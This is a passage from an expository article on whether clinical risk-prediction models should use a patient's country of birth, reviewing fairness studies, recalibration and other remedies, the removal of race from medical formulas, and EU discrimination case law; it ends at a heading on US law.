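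A Danish study by Heltø, Rosager and colleagues (2023), *Predicting Short-Term Mortality in Older Patients Discharged from Acute Hospitalizations*, predicted death within 30 days among 107,132 patients aged 65 or over who had gone home after a hospital stay of a day or less. With age, sex, blood tests, diagnoses and prescriptions among the predictors, the AUROC was 0.860. Adding four "sociodemographic variables" (living situation, marital status, education and income) raised it to 0.861. Country of birth wasn't one of them, so the study didn't test the effect of leaving it out, though readers could easily mistake the result for evidence that birthplace doesn't matter.

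Heltø and colleagues' results do support a narrower claim, that social information may add little to how well a model ranks patients by risk when it already has good measures of how ill they are. They prefer the simpler model partly because doctors would have to do extra work to collect the additional variables. That is a good reason to leave a variable out, and it applies to country of birth wherever hospitals don't routinely record it, provided somebody has checked the model's calibration for migrants.

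### Moving the errors between groups

The most detailed comparison uses race and ethnicity. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* covers 4,230 patients in Southern California who had surgery for bowel cancer. The researchers predicted whether the cancer would return within three years, so that doctors could offer closer follow-up to patients with a risk of 5% or more. They set the threshold this low because missing a recurrence is much worse than doing an unnecessary test.

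Cancer returned in 9.5% of White patients, 12.5% of Asian and Pacific Islander patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients and 13.8% of Black patients. The AUROC was 0.75 with or without race and ethnicity, but the error rates changed:

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate, without race | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| False negative rate, with race | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
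| False positive rate, without race | 69.1% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 64.4% |
| False positive rate, with race | 64.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% |

These percentages represent small numbers of patients. The fall from 10.0% to 1.6% among Asian and Pacific Islander patients is about five people. The model with race missed roughly ten fewer recurrences across the three minority groups and roughly ten more among White patients, so the total stayed at about 34. It also flagged about 65 more patients whose cancer didn't return. Including race therefore mainly changed which patients' recurrences were missed, and it led to some extra tests.

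The researchers conclude that including race and ethnicity made the model fairer on several measures, and they have good evidence for this on calibration. Without race, the predictions for Black patients were too close to the average, so they were too high for low-risk patients and too low for high-risk ones. Adding race largely corrected this. But the largest gap in false positive rates between groups grew from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points, while the largest gap in false negative rates shrank only from 8.9 to 7.6, a decrease that could be due to chance.

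Changes in net benefit were also mixed. As a share of the highest possible value, it rose from 65.7% to 67.5% for Asian and Pacific Islander patients and from 65.2% to 66.2% for Hispanic patients. It fell for Black and White patients, and slightly overall. For Hispanic patients, giving everyone close follow-up achieved 67.5%, more than either model. At a threshold this low, whether to use a model at all may matter more than whether it includes race.

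*Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model* reports a similar trade-off. Without race and ethnicity, the model overestimated risk in some groups and underestimated it in others. Including them corrected the calibration. Among women who later developed advanced cancer, the model then classified a larger share of Black and Hispanic women as at least intermediate risk, but a smaller share of Asian and White women.

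Removing variables can change which individuals a model flags while its overall performance stays about the same. Major and Aphinyanaphongs (2020), in *Development, implementation, and prospective validation of a model*, built a model for New York hospitals that flags patients likely to die or enter a hospice within 60 days. They then retrained it without race, ethnicity, preferred language or religion. The AUROC went from 0.872 to 0.882, well within the margin of error. The original model flagged 72 patients and the new one 48, but only 31 were on both lists.

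Major and Aphinyanaphongs checked whether the new model had begun to rely on other demographic variables instead, and found no clear pattern. Gaps in error rates between the Brooklyn hospital and the others seemed to widen. The lists may have changed simply because training this type of model involves random choices. When a threshold picks out about one patient in a thousand, small changes can reshuffle the list. Retraining the original model with new random choices would show how much of the turnover is unrelated to race or language.

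### The case for leaving it out

Most of the debate so far has been about race. The arguments against using race as a predictor also apply to country of birth, though not all equally strongly.

One objection to using birthplace is that it judges patients by the average of a group they didn't choose to join. The usual reply is that age and sex do the same. Unlike age, though, birthplace is also used to tell people that they don't belong in the country. A migrant who has heard this may react badly to a form that adds risk points for being born in Turkey, and some may lie about their birthplace or avoid care.

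A clinic could in principle measure this harm by putting the birthplace question on half its forms and comparing how many patients in each group return. In the interpreter example, a model with birthplace would get all 2,000 foreign-born patients treated, compared with 1,400 for the model with the flag. If the question drove away more than 30% of foreign-born patients, fewer of them would get treatment than with the flag. Even a smaller loss might outweigh the benefit of using birthplace, because people who avoid a clinic also miss its other services.

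Critics of race in medicine also worry that including it in a formula makes a social category look biological. This is less of a problem for birthplace, because people generally know that a country is a place, but Diabetes Australia's calculator still lists region of birth under "genetic factors". A better label would help, such as "context-specific marker", the term Anindya and colleagues use. They also advise against applying birthplace's weight in another country, where migrants have different origins and face different conditions, but a doctor who sees only the final score won't read that advice.

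A third argument is that a model trained on unequal care will preserve the inequality. Whether it does depends on how well the records capture migrants' illness and how the score is used. If migrants get worse treatment and therefore have more heart attacks, a model that includes country of birth gives them higher scores. Higher scores help them if they lead to preventive care, but hurt them if a hospital uses the scores to decide who is too sick for a transplant. If missed diagnoses make migrants' scores too low, removing country of birth can reduce the error, but proxies may bring part of it back.

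The simplest argument for leaving out country of birth is that two patients with the same clinical features should get the same care, wherever they were born. This is appealing when the clinical features capture the risk. When they don't, patients with the same data can have different risks, and giving them the same care means giving one of them the wrong care. If proxies remain in the model, patients with the same clinical features are sure to get the same care only if they also have the same language and address. In the interpreter example, two foreign-born patients with identical risk get different care because one speaks the local language better.

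### The case for keeping it in

Supporters of including country of birth start with accuracy. If a model has no information about birthplace, its predictions for both groups move towards the overall average, and those for the smaller group move further. Let *d* be the difference in risk between foreign-born and native-born patients, and *q* the foreign-born share of patients. The model then underestimates risk for the foreign-born by (1 − q) × d and overestimates it for the native-born by q × d. In the interpreter example, before the developers add the flag, the errors are 8 and 2 percentage points. If only 5% of patients were foreign-born, the errors would be 9.5 and 0.5 points. Leaving out the variable would then barely affect predictions for the native-born majority, and a developer who looked only at overall calibration would hardly notice the problem.

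This is a strong argument, but it depends on *d* being a real difference in risk. For tuberculosis, the figures leave little doubt that it is. A difference in recorded depression diagnoses is much weaker evidence, because it could come from differences in who sees a doctor.

It also concerns averages, and the lower-risk Kenya-born patients in the first example got worse predictions once the model included birthplace. Supporters of including birthplace can reply that leaving it out only puts the patient in a larger group, which doesn't make the prediction more individual. That's true, but it doesn't show that the smaller group is better for every patient.

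Better predictions also have to lead to better decisions. In the bowel cancer study, missed recurrences fell among minority patients, but unnecessary follow-up rose. Most people would accept that trade-off if the follow-up were a blood test or a scan, but they might not if it were an operation.

Another argument for including birthplace is that it lets a model give other predictors less weight for groups in which they are less reliable. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* makes a similar argument about race and family history of bowel cancer. The researchers compared a screening algorithm that did not use race with one that gave family history a different weight for Black participants, in case the information was less reliable for them.

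The same could apply to migrants who have lost touch with relatives or come from places where doctors rarely diagnosed cancer. Suppose a fifth of people have a parent with a particular cancer and a 10% risk of getting it themselves, while everyone else has a 4% risk. Native-born patients answer a question about family history correctly. Foreign-born patients, a fifth of the total, answer no better than chance, so their average risk is 5.2% whatever they say. A model without birthplace estimates the risk at about 9% for anyone who answers yes and 4.2% for anyone who answers no. If screening starts at 5%, every foreign-born patient who answers no wrongly misses out. A model that includes birthplace can assign all foreign-born patients a 5.2% risk, regardless of their answer.

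Migrants' answers about family history are rarely useless, and some migrants know their family history very well. For these patients, the adjustment discards good information. A follow-up question, such as whether the patient knows what their parents died of, might identify who knows their family history better than birthplace does.

Supporters argue that removing a variable can hide an inequality. The bowel cancer researchers cite work on kidney function in which equations without race made the differences in kidney failure and death between Black and White patients look smaller. They worry that this could draw attention away from the causes. They accept that including race does not address those causes and call it a "practical but short-term solution".

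A hospital can record birthplace without using it to calculate risk. Mustafa and colleagues' final diabetes model doesn't use birthplace, but the birth records still contain it, so anyone with the data could calculate the observed/expected ratio for women born abroad. A hospital that stops recording birthplace can't find out whether leaving it out of the model was a mistake.

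## Replacing the variable or correcting the model by group

Besides using country of birth or ignoring it, developers can measure the factors it stands for or correct the model for particular groups. Most of these remedies need more data than the original model did, and several still require asking patients where they were born.

### Measuring the cause directly

If country of birth is a proxy for low income, a developer can use income instead. In *Socioeconomic status and migration background as predictors*, van Dokkum, Kraaijenbrink and colleagues (2026) did this to predict hospital admission or death within 30 days among 145,445 Dutch patients who had seen their GP with a chest infection. After adjustment for age, existing illnesses and other clinical predictors, the odds of admission or death were 1.46 times as high in the poorest group as in the richest (interval 1.31 to 1.62).

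The researchers conclude that income and wealth are strong predictors and that migration background isn't. This is fair as a statement about ranking patients, because adding migration background didn't change the AUROC. But it did improve the fit slightly, lowering the AIC by more than 10 points, which counts as strong support by their own rule. In practice, a GP can't look up household wealth during a consultation; the researchers got it by linking records at the national statistics office.

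For tuberculosis, the direct measurement is a blood test for infection. *Tuberculosis progression rates in U.S. Immigrants following screening with interferon-gamma release assays* followed 1,152 high-risk immigrants who did not have active disease when they arrived in San Francisco, of whom 513 tested positive and 639 negative. Over an average of 6.7 years, seven people developed tuberculosis. Even if all seven had tested positive, nearly 99% of those who tested positive did not develop the disease, though preventive treatment may have helped. *Clinical Application of Interferon-γ Release Assays for the Prevention of Tuberculosis* reports that very few people who test positive in other low-incidence countries develop tuberculosis either, and that patients with severely weakened immune systems can test negative and still develop it.

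Some other predictors therefore remain useful alongside the test. The screening simulation in *Cost-effectiveness of screening with transcriptional signatures for incipient TB among U.S. migrants* estimates each person's risk from age, year of entry, years since arrival and country of origin.

Years since arrival are cheap to record. *Health Risk Behaviours by Immigrants' Duration of Residence* recommends using them alongside country of origin and age at migration, not in their place. Data on overweight in Portugal, from *Association between length of residence and overweight among adult immigrants in Portugal*, show what a simple "immigrant" category can miss. After adjustment, immigrants and natives had the same odds of being overweight. Compared with the newest arrivals, however, immigrants who had been there for 15 years or more had 27% higher odds, and those who had been there for five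 to nine years had 21% lower odds. A model with one weight per year of residence would miss that dip. (The published intervals are suspiciously narrow for a survey, so the dip may be less certain than it looks.)

A substitute variable can also disadvantage the people it was meant to help. Family history is an unreliable predictor for some migrants, and *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development* warns that it can give recent immigrants too few risk points.

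### Adding data about the neighbourhood

Hospitals that have no data on a patient's income usually have the patient's address. In *Evaluating the Impact of Social Determinants on Health Prediction*, Yang, Kwak and colleagues (2023) linked 54,380 admissions of intensive care patients in Boston to public data on income, education, transport and other conditions in the patients' counties. They then predicted death in hospital, death within a year and readmission within 30 days.

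The AUROC didn't improve for any of the three, but some other measures did. With one set of county data, the average calibration error for deaths in hospital fell from 0.11 to 0.03 and the false positive rate from 9% to 4%. With another, the false positive rate for readmission fell from 35% to 27%. In both cases the model also identified fewer of the patients who had the outcome.

Lowering every prediction would have had much the same effect as adding the social data. Before the researchers added those data, the calibration error for readmission was 0.39 and only 6% of patients were readmitted, so the predictions must have been far too high. Ordinary recalibration might have fixed that without any information about counties.

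Yang and colleagues also looked separately at patients with diabetes who didn't speak English, the closest group in the study to migrants. Of 81 comparisons, social data significantly improved the measure in three and worsened it in two, while chance alone would produce about four significant results.

County data may be too coarse. All the Boston patients lived in Massachusetts, which has 14 counties, so a newly arrived refugee and a surgeon in the same county got the same values. Yang and colleagues expect information about individuals to work better, but fewer than 15% of participants in a national American study they also used had completed its social survey.

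### Recalibrating by group

Recalibration keeps the model and adjusts its output. In the usual version, the developer takes the model's score *s* and fits two new numbers to the outcomes of the group in question:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b × s)))

Here *a* moves every prediction up or down, and *b* spreads them out or pulls them together. If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 1, a predicted risk of 10% becomes about 15%. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, a study from a New York health system, reports that fitting both numbers generally worked better than fitting only *a*.

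In the largest test, *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration* (2021), Barda, Yona and colleagues applied an American heart-risk model and the fracture model FRAX, each to more than a million patients in Israel. They defined groups by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. Both models were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in many of the groups.

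Their method is a form of multicalibration. The algorithm searches for a group in which predicted and observed risk differ by more than a set tolerance and shifts that group's predictions to close the gap. It then repeats the search, because the shift may have worsened calibration in an overlapping group, and stops when no gap exceeds the tolerance. This reduced the variance between groups in overall calibration by 98.8% for the heart model and 94.3% for FRAX, equivalent to reductions in standard deviation of about 89% and 76%.

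These results come from patients whose data the algorithm had not used, but who belonged to the same health organisation. *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models* (Kapash, Barda and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested a related method on patients who differed from those in the original data. Across two experiments, including a simulation of migration, recalibration still reduced the average error by 71.8%.

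Other attempts have been less successful. *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations* describes an American heart score recalibrated for Singapore. Calibration improved in one study population, but in another the score still misestimated risk for Chinese men and women and for Malay women. In *The ARIC predictive model reliably predicted risk of type II diabetes*, the original Framingham diabetes model predicted that 2.0% of an Asian population would develop the disease, but 7.8% did. After recalibration, it predicted 16.9%. A correction fitted to that population's outcomes would at least have matched its average risk.

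### Why 20 events are too few

Barda and colleagues required at least 5,000 people in every group. Most hospitals would have fewer than that for most countries of birth, and the number of events matters more than the number of people.

Suppose 2,000 patients come from one country and a model correctly gives them an average risk of 1%, so it predicts 20 events. The model needs no correction. But the number of events that occur will usually be somewhere between 12 and 29, just by chance. If the hospital multiplies its predictions for this group by the observed/expected ratio, this is what happens to a patient whose real risk is 10%:

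| Events observed | Correction factor | Patient's corrected risk |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.60 | 6.0% |
| 16 | 0.80 | 8.0% |
| 20 | 1.00 | 10.0% |
| 24 | 1.20 | 12.0% |
| 29 | 1.45 | 14.5% |

The factor has roughly a 31% chance of being wrong by a quarter or more. If the hospital re-estimates it every few years, the patient could cross the treatment threshold several times without any change in health.

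The typical random error in a ratio based on *n* events is about 1/√*n*, which is 22% for 20 events. With 20 events, correcting the model improves predictions on average only if the true ratio is above about 1.3 or below about 0.8. The Surinamese men in The Hague had 300 events and a ratio of 1.92, so the random error is 6% and the correction is clearly worthwhile. Estimating a ratio to within 10% either way takes almost 400 events.

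Smoothing helps here, as it does with target encoding. For example, if a country has 28 observed events and 20 predicted, adding 20 to both numbers lowers its correction factor from 1.4 to 1.2. If the true ratio is 1.4, however, smoothing leaves half the error uncorrected.

Using the disease rate of the country of origin avoids estimating from small numbers but may be even less accurate. Domaszewska and colleagues found that recent migrants to Europe from the Philippines had less than half the tuberculosis rate estimated for the Philippines. For recent migrants from five African countries, including Somalia and Sudan, the rate was two to five times the estimate for the home country.

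A small sample can also hide the need for a correction. In an American cancer study, *A machine learning framework supporting prospective clinical decisions applied to risk prediction*, the interval for every racial group included perfect calibration, but the interval for Black patients was about seven times as wide as that for White patients.

### Fitting separate models

With a separate model for each group, every weight and even the list of predictors can differ between groups. The largest test of this approach, *Mitigating health inequities with machine learning* (2026), grouped people by ethnicity rather than birthplace. It covered 2.4 million people in England who had caught COVID-19. The researchers built 104 models for 19 ethnic groups to predict heart attacks, strokes and similar events within a year, and compared them with a single model for everyone.

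For most groups, separate models ranked patients about as well as the shared model, had a similar net benefit and were somewhat better calibrated. The exceptions were African patients, whose AUROC rose by 2.04%, and Arab patients, whose AUROC rose by 5.89%. The estimates for Arab patients varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 1.95% to 10.11%.

Better predictors helped about as much as separate models. Using machine learning to choose the predictors, instead of taking them from QRISK3, an established British heart-risk model, raised the AUROC by an average of 3.00%. Some of the group-specific predictors, such as autoimmune liver disease for Bangladeshi patients, may reflect real associations, but with 51 candidate predictors and 19 groups, others are probably due to chance.

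Afrose and Song report more consistently positive results from customised models, which improved predictions of hospital deaths and cancer survival for minority patients.

The English project had unusually good data. *Towards mitigating health inequity via machine learning* (Allery, Pineda-Moncusí and colleagues, 2023), an earlier account of the work, reports that 96% of patients had a recorded ethnicity after several databases were linked. Few places could support a separate model for each of 200 countries of birth, and a hospital would then have to maintain and check every model. Someone would also have to decide which model to use for a patient born in Sudan to Greek parents.

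### Changing the threshold

A hospital can instead leave the predictions alone and use a different treatment threshold for one group. If SCORE2 predicts about half the real risk of Surinamese men, lowering their threshold from 10% to 5.2% selects the same men as multiplying their predictions by 1.92. Changing the threshold is easy, but it needs the same outcome data as recalibration and is just as unstable in small groups. It also leaves the predictions wrong, so a doctor will still tell a man whose real risk is 11.5% that it is 6%.

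When a model is already well calibrated, separate thresholds have a different purpose, such as making the false negative rates equal. But two people with the same risk are then treated differently because of where they were born, as in the diabetes clinic example, and this may be illegal in some countries.

In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025) instead tried to train models to miss fewer cases. The models predicted which emergency patients at two Boston hospitals would be admitted. One method rewarded the model both for overall accuracy and for a low false negative rate in the group where that rate was highest. The model can't score better merely by doing worse on the other groups.

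The average false negative rate across groups defined by race and gender fell from 14.2% to 12.5% for adults, and from 10.8% to 10.2% for children. Lett and colleagues also tried multicalibration, which cut the average calibration error from 0.083 to 0.065 for adults and from 0.111 to 0.080 for children. Neither method changed the AUROC by more than 0.01. They excluded groups smaller than 0.1% of the sample from the recalibration to avoid fitting noise. That threshold is low for the children's data, where 0.1% of the half used for training is about 11 visits.

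### Hiding the group from the model's output

Adversarial training uses two models. The first predicts the disease, and the second, called the adversary, tries to work out the patient's group from the first model's output. The developer trains the first model to minimise

prediction error − λ × adversary's error

so it does best when its predictions are accurate but reveal little about the group. The number λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up. If the adversary receives only the predicted risk, this pushes the model towards equal selection rates. If it also receives the true outcome, it pushes towards equalised odds.

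An advantage for clinics is that developers need to know patients' groups only during training. Nobody has to ask a new patient about birthplace.

In a 2023 paper, *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning*, Jenny Yang, Soltan and colleagues tested adversarial training on COVID-19 screening in British hospitals, aiming to reduce differences between ethnic groups and between hospitals. The training brought the models closer to equalised odds, and more than 98% of the patients the models cleared did not have COVID-19.

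That last figure is less impressive than it sounds. If 5% of arriving patients are infected, a model that misses 30% of them and wrongly flags 20% of uninfected patients still has a negative predictive value of 98%.

Preventing a model's output from revealing a patient's group makes sense when differences between groups come from how hospitals collected the data. It makes much less sense for tuberculosis, because hiding birthplace in this way would mean discarding most of what is known about who is at risk.

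These methods have little record of use in everyday care. In *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues (2026) reviewed 16 studies published up to October 2024. They rated 11 as preliminary technical evidence and five, including Barda and colleagues' work, as clinical validation. None of the studies had tested its method in a clinical workflow.

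### What happened when medicine removed race

Race is the nearest precedent, because hospitals have already removed it from widely used formulas and some of them have counted the results.

Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The 2009 version of the standard American equation, CKD-EPI, multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. US patients can start accruing waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20. The multiplier raised a Black patient's result from 18 to 20.9, so the patient had to wait until the disease got worse. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) describes how the calculation delayed Black patients' access to transplants for years.

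In 2021, developers removed the race multiplier and refitted the equation using creatinine, age and sex. Twelve health systems around Philadelphia then adopted a race-free equation, and 721 patients moved onto or up the transplant list, according to AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms*. Of these patients, 63 received a kidney in 2023, according to Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024). Because there aren't enough kidneys, some other patients must have waited longer.

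Lung tests compare the air a patient can blow out with the amount expected for someone of the same age, sex and height. Older equations set the expected amount lower for Black people, so damaged lungs could look normal. In 2023, the main European and American lung societies endorsed equations that average across racial groups, as *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* explains. The paper cites estimates that the change improves early diagnosis in Black people, and a study suggesting it may also improve their access to lung transplants.

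Averaging across groups also affects everyone else. In *Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations* (2024), Diao, He and colleagues estimated that it could raise annual disability payments by more than $1 billion for Black American veterans and lower them by $0.5 billion for White veterans.

KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* notes that the older American heart risk calculator, by contrast, gave Black patients a higher risk than others with the same risk factors, which could lead doctors to prescribe them more statins. The American Heart Association published a replacement, PREVENT, in 2023. It leaves out race, adds kidney function, and lets doctors include an index of neighbourhood deprivation.

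In another 2024 study, Diao, Shi and colleagues estimated that PREVENT would reduce the number of Americans taking or qualifying for statins by 14.3 million if the treatment thresholds stayed the same. The changes would affect a larger share of Black adults than White adults. Most of the reduction happens because the old equations predicted too many heart attacks and strokes in general, not because PREVENT removes race. A lower threshold could restore many people's eligibility.

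According to *Advancing health equity in proactive health management*, the British cardiovascular risk models QRISK3 and QR4 include both ethnicity and deprivation, and their developers checked calibration by subgroup.

The American move away from race-based tools, which KFF reviewed in November 2026, is incomplete. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) describes uneven adoption of the kidney equation. In New York City, seven health systems in the CERCA coalition removed race from one of three priority algorithms in the coalition's first years. DiMe's *De-implementing racial bias in healthcare* reports that five of the eight institutions working on lung tests were still planning the change in 2024.

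### How far the precedent applies to birthplace

Removing the race adjustment helped Black patients get kidney transplants because the adjustment had made them look healthier than they were. Most birthplace adjustments in this field instead raise predicted risk. AUSDRISK gives extra points to people born in Asia, so deleting the question would leave fewer of them above the threshold for a blood test. The heart equations are a better guide to the effect of that deletion. The Swedish model for people with bipolar disorder is closer to the kidney case because it lowers the predicted risk of foreign-born patients.

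The kidney researchers could also check their estimates against accurate measurements of kidney function in a sample of people. A five-year risk of diabetes cannot be measured directly, so researchers can only compare it with later diagnoses, and doctors may miss diabetes more often in migrants.

The kidney equation's developers refitted it instead of just deleting the multiplier, and that lesson applies well to AUSDRISK. If Australian officials removed the birthplace question and changed nothing else, everyone born in the listed regions would lose 2 points. If they also refitted the score, other predictors such as waist size might make up for part of the lost points.

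Averaging across groups, as the lung societies did, would be harder with country of birth than with race. A handful of racial categories can be weighted equally, but if 200 countries are weighted equally, a few patients from a small country have a very large influence on the average. If countries are weighted by their number of patients instead, the native-born dominate it.

### When a demographic predictor may stay

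*Hidden in Plain Sight*, a 2020 article by Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, sets out the best-known criteria for judging a race adjustment: whether the evidence for it is robust, whether a plausible causal mechanism could explain the racial difference, and whether using it would reduce or worsen health inequities.

Birthplace meets all three criteria in a model that decides whom to test for tuberculosis. The difference in rates is very large, infection before migration explains it, and migrants get a useful test. AUSDRISK is less clear-cut. Its odds ratios for southern Europe and Asia come from a survey that began in 1999, and the mechanism could be diet, ancestry or both, but the points lead to more testing in groups with more diabetes. The Swedish bipolar model does badly on these criteria because, if missed diagnoses explain part of the lower risk, the adjustment steers preventive treatment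 away from people who already get too little care.

The second question is the most disputed. Manski argues that a predictor need not be a cause, and the expert panel behind the 2024 GUIDE statement took a similar view. The statement lists 31 points for developers and hospitals to consider when race helps to predict an outcome. The panel distinguished prediction from causal explanation and, like Paulus and Kent, gave more weight to whether a hospital is rationing care. By that standard, the same birthplace variable could be acceptable in a statin calculator but not in a transplant ranking. In *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023) are more critical of using race as a stand-in for biology, but they too recommend a "race-aware" approach that takes account of racism and social conditions.

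Hospitals that buy models need criteria as much as developers do. *Critical Appraisal for Racial and Ethnic Equity in Clinical Prediction Models Extension* (Siddique, Evans and colleagues, 2023) offers a tool for judging whether a published model is at risk of racial or ethnic bias. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) provides criteria for keeping race or ancestry in a model, a pre-purchase checklist and sample contract clauses. Runquist acknowledges that most of the evidence concerns bias against Black patients. A hospital that asks a vendor how well a model works for patients born in Turkey or Vietnam may therefore find that nobody has checked, and would then have to test the model on its own records.

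## When the law treats birthplace as ethnic or national origin

Even if country of birth improves a model's predictions, whether a hospital may use it depends on the legal system. US federal law prohibits discrimination by "national origin", which plainly covers birthplace. European Union equality law prohibits discrimination by "racial or ethnic origin", and it isn't clear whether that includes birthplace. The two leading European cases are about a car loan and public housing, so their consequences for medicine have to be inferred.

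### A car loan in Denmark

Ismar Huskic was born in Bosnia and Herzegovina in 1975, moved to Denmark in 1993 and became a Danish citizen in 2000. He and his partner later borrowed money for a second-hand car, and the dealer emailed copies of their driving licences to the lender, Jyske Finans. Danish licences show the holder's birthplace but not their nationality. The lender's internal rules required extra identification from anyone born outside the EU and EFTA (Norway, Iceland, Switzerland and Liechtenstein), so Jyske Finans asked Huskic for a copy of his passport or residence permit. It asked for nothing more from his partner, who was born in Denmark.

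Denmark's Equal Treatment Board awarded Huskic compensation. The lender argued that money-laundering rules obliged it to check, and a Danish appeal court asked the EU's highest court how to interpret the Race Equality Directive of 2000. The directive bans two things:

- Direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of their racial or ethnic origin.
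- Indirect discrimination is applying an apparently neutral rule that puts people of some ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. The rule is lawful if it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union found neither direct nor indirect discrimination. On direct discrimination, it reasoned that ethnicity rests on several shared features, such as nationality, religion, language and traditions. Birthplace might be one of them, but it can't replace all the others, and nobody can presume that a country has only one ethnic group. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Wahl, had already concluded that one can learn "surprisingly little" about a person's ethnic origin from their birthplace, as quoted in Farkas (2017), *The European silence on race*.

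As a description of the data, this is about right, since people born in Kenya or Suriname can have very different ancestries.

The Court's reasoning on indirect discrimination is weaker. Huskic's side argued that the rule favoured ethnic Danes, whatever his own ethnicity. The Court replied that the rule applied equally to everyone born outside the EU and EFTA, and that a claimant must show a disadvantage for a particular ethnic origin. But a rule can burden some ethnic groups much more than others without matching any of them exactly. Suppose 1% of a lender's ethnic Danish customers were born outside the EU and EFTA, compared with 50% of its other customers. The other customers would be 50 times as likely to face the extra check, even if they included people of 40 ethnic origins.

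In *Race, Housing, and the Limits of EU Anti-Discrimination Law*, De Vries and Ganty (2026) also object to the Court's reasoning on direct discrimination. They argue that, in practice, a single feature such as a surname, skin colour or nationality can be the only reason someone is treated worse, if people in that setting take it as a sign of ethnicity. A lender who distrusts Bosnians doesn't first check an applicant's religion and language. De Vries and Ganty also see a loophole for governments, which could base exclusionary rules on criteria that the law doesn't formally protect.

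Speaking shortly before the judgment, Farkas criticised European courts for a related habit of classifying discrimination through a proxy as merely indirect. This classification can hide deliberate discrimination. It can also leave out people who don't belong to the targeted group but suffer from the same rule, such as a non-Roma shopkeeper in a mostly Roma district.

### Denmark's "non-Western" neighbourhoods

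The Court returned to the question in December 2025, in another Danish case. Denmark's public housing law designates poor neighbourhoods as "transformation areas" (formerly "hard ghettos") if "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" have made up more than half the residents for five years. Landlords there must cut the share of public family housing by 2030, ending leases if necessary. Tenants in Slagelse and Copenhagen sued.

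The Danish criterion is a form of migrant background. An immigrant is someone born abroad with no parent who was both born in Denmark and a Danish citizen. Most descendants are people born in Denmark who also have no such parent. "Western" means the EU, the UK, the US, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and a few other European countries. A person with a Japanese background is therefore non-Western in Denmark, although the Dutch authorities used to class them as Western.

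*Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, repeats that a person's nationality, country of birth or parents' country of birth is not enough on its own to establish ethnic origin. But the Court also held that a criterion covering several ethnic origins can be directly or inseparably linked to ethnic origin. De Vries and Ganty explain that the Danish criterion could have such a link because it combines the person's birthplace, the parents' birthplace and nationality, and the law's division of countries into Western and non-Western. Judges may also consider the context, including the law's preparatory documents.

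The Court left the final decision to the Danish judges. Under its ruling, reproduced in FRA's *CJEU Case C-417/23 / Judgment* (2025), the law discriminates directly if it is based on the ethnic origin of most residents and treats all residents worse than those of comparable areas. This test also covers ethnic Danes who live in the affected areas, which addresses Farkas's concern about people outside the targeted group.

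The Court stated that indirect discrimination does not require the disadvantage to affect only one ethnic origin. This seems to undercut the second half of *Jyske Finans*, where it counted against Huskic that the lender's rule affected people of every origin. His indirect discrimination argument might do better today, though the lender could still try to justify the rule.

### What this could mean for a risk score

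The Race Equality Directive covers "social protection, including social security and healthcare" as well as services available to the public. It therefore probably applies to a clinic that uses a score to decide who gets a test, whether the clinic is public or private.

If a Dutch clinic adopted a diabetes questionnaire that adds points for being born in Asia, a claim of direct discrimination would probably fail under both judgments, because birthplace is a single criterion. A model that uses migrant background is more vulnerable to such a claim, because it combines the patient's birthplace with the parents' and may also sort countries into groups, as the Danish law does. Migrant background predicts childhood tuberculosis in the Netherlands much better than the child's own birthplace does, but it is also closer to what the Court regards as ethnic origin.

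The AUSDRISK paper states that its developers classified ethnicity by country of birth. If a European team wrote the same about its model, a claimant could also cite that statement as evidence that the model used birthplace as a proxy for ethnicity.

A claimant would also have to show less favourable treatment. In AUSDRISK, the extra points help migrants get a blood test, so the claimant would be the native-born woman who scores 11. In the Swedish model for people with bipolar disorder, foreign birth lowers the predicted risk, so the claimant would be a migrant who doesn't get preventive treatment.

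Much then depends on which patients are in a "comparable situation". If patients are comparable when they give the same answers to every other question, any weight for birthplace treats comparable people differently. If they are comparable when they have the same real risk, a well-calibrated model treats them alike, and leaving birthplace out may create the difference in treatment. In the housing case, the Court compared neighbourhoods with similar social conditions and different shares of immigrants, which resembles the first definition. But a medical defendant could reasonably argue for the second, and no court has settled the question.

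If a court treated the use of birthplace as indirect discrimination, the clinic could try to justify it. This should be easy for tuberculosis screening, because the difference in rates is enormous and the test benefits the patient. A diabetes score might be harder to justify as necessary if a cheap blood sugar test for everyone would do instead. The Court also told the Danish judges to check whether the housing law pursued its aim consistently, since it did not apply to similar areas without a non-Western majority. A hospital might likewise have to explain why it adjusts for birth in Turkey but not for poverty, when both raise the risk.

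Hospitals in Europe still face legal risk after removing birthplace from a model. SCORE2 doesn't use origin, but it still underestimated Surinamese men's cardiovascular risk in The Hague. A neutral chart that leaves one group undertreated fits the definition of indirect discrimination fairly well, and the definition doesn't require intent. The hospital would have to show that relying on the chart was appropriate and necessary, which is harder after an audit of the chart's errors has been published.

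### National origin in the United States

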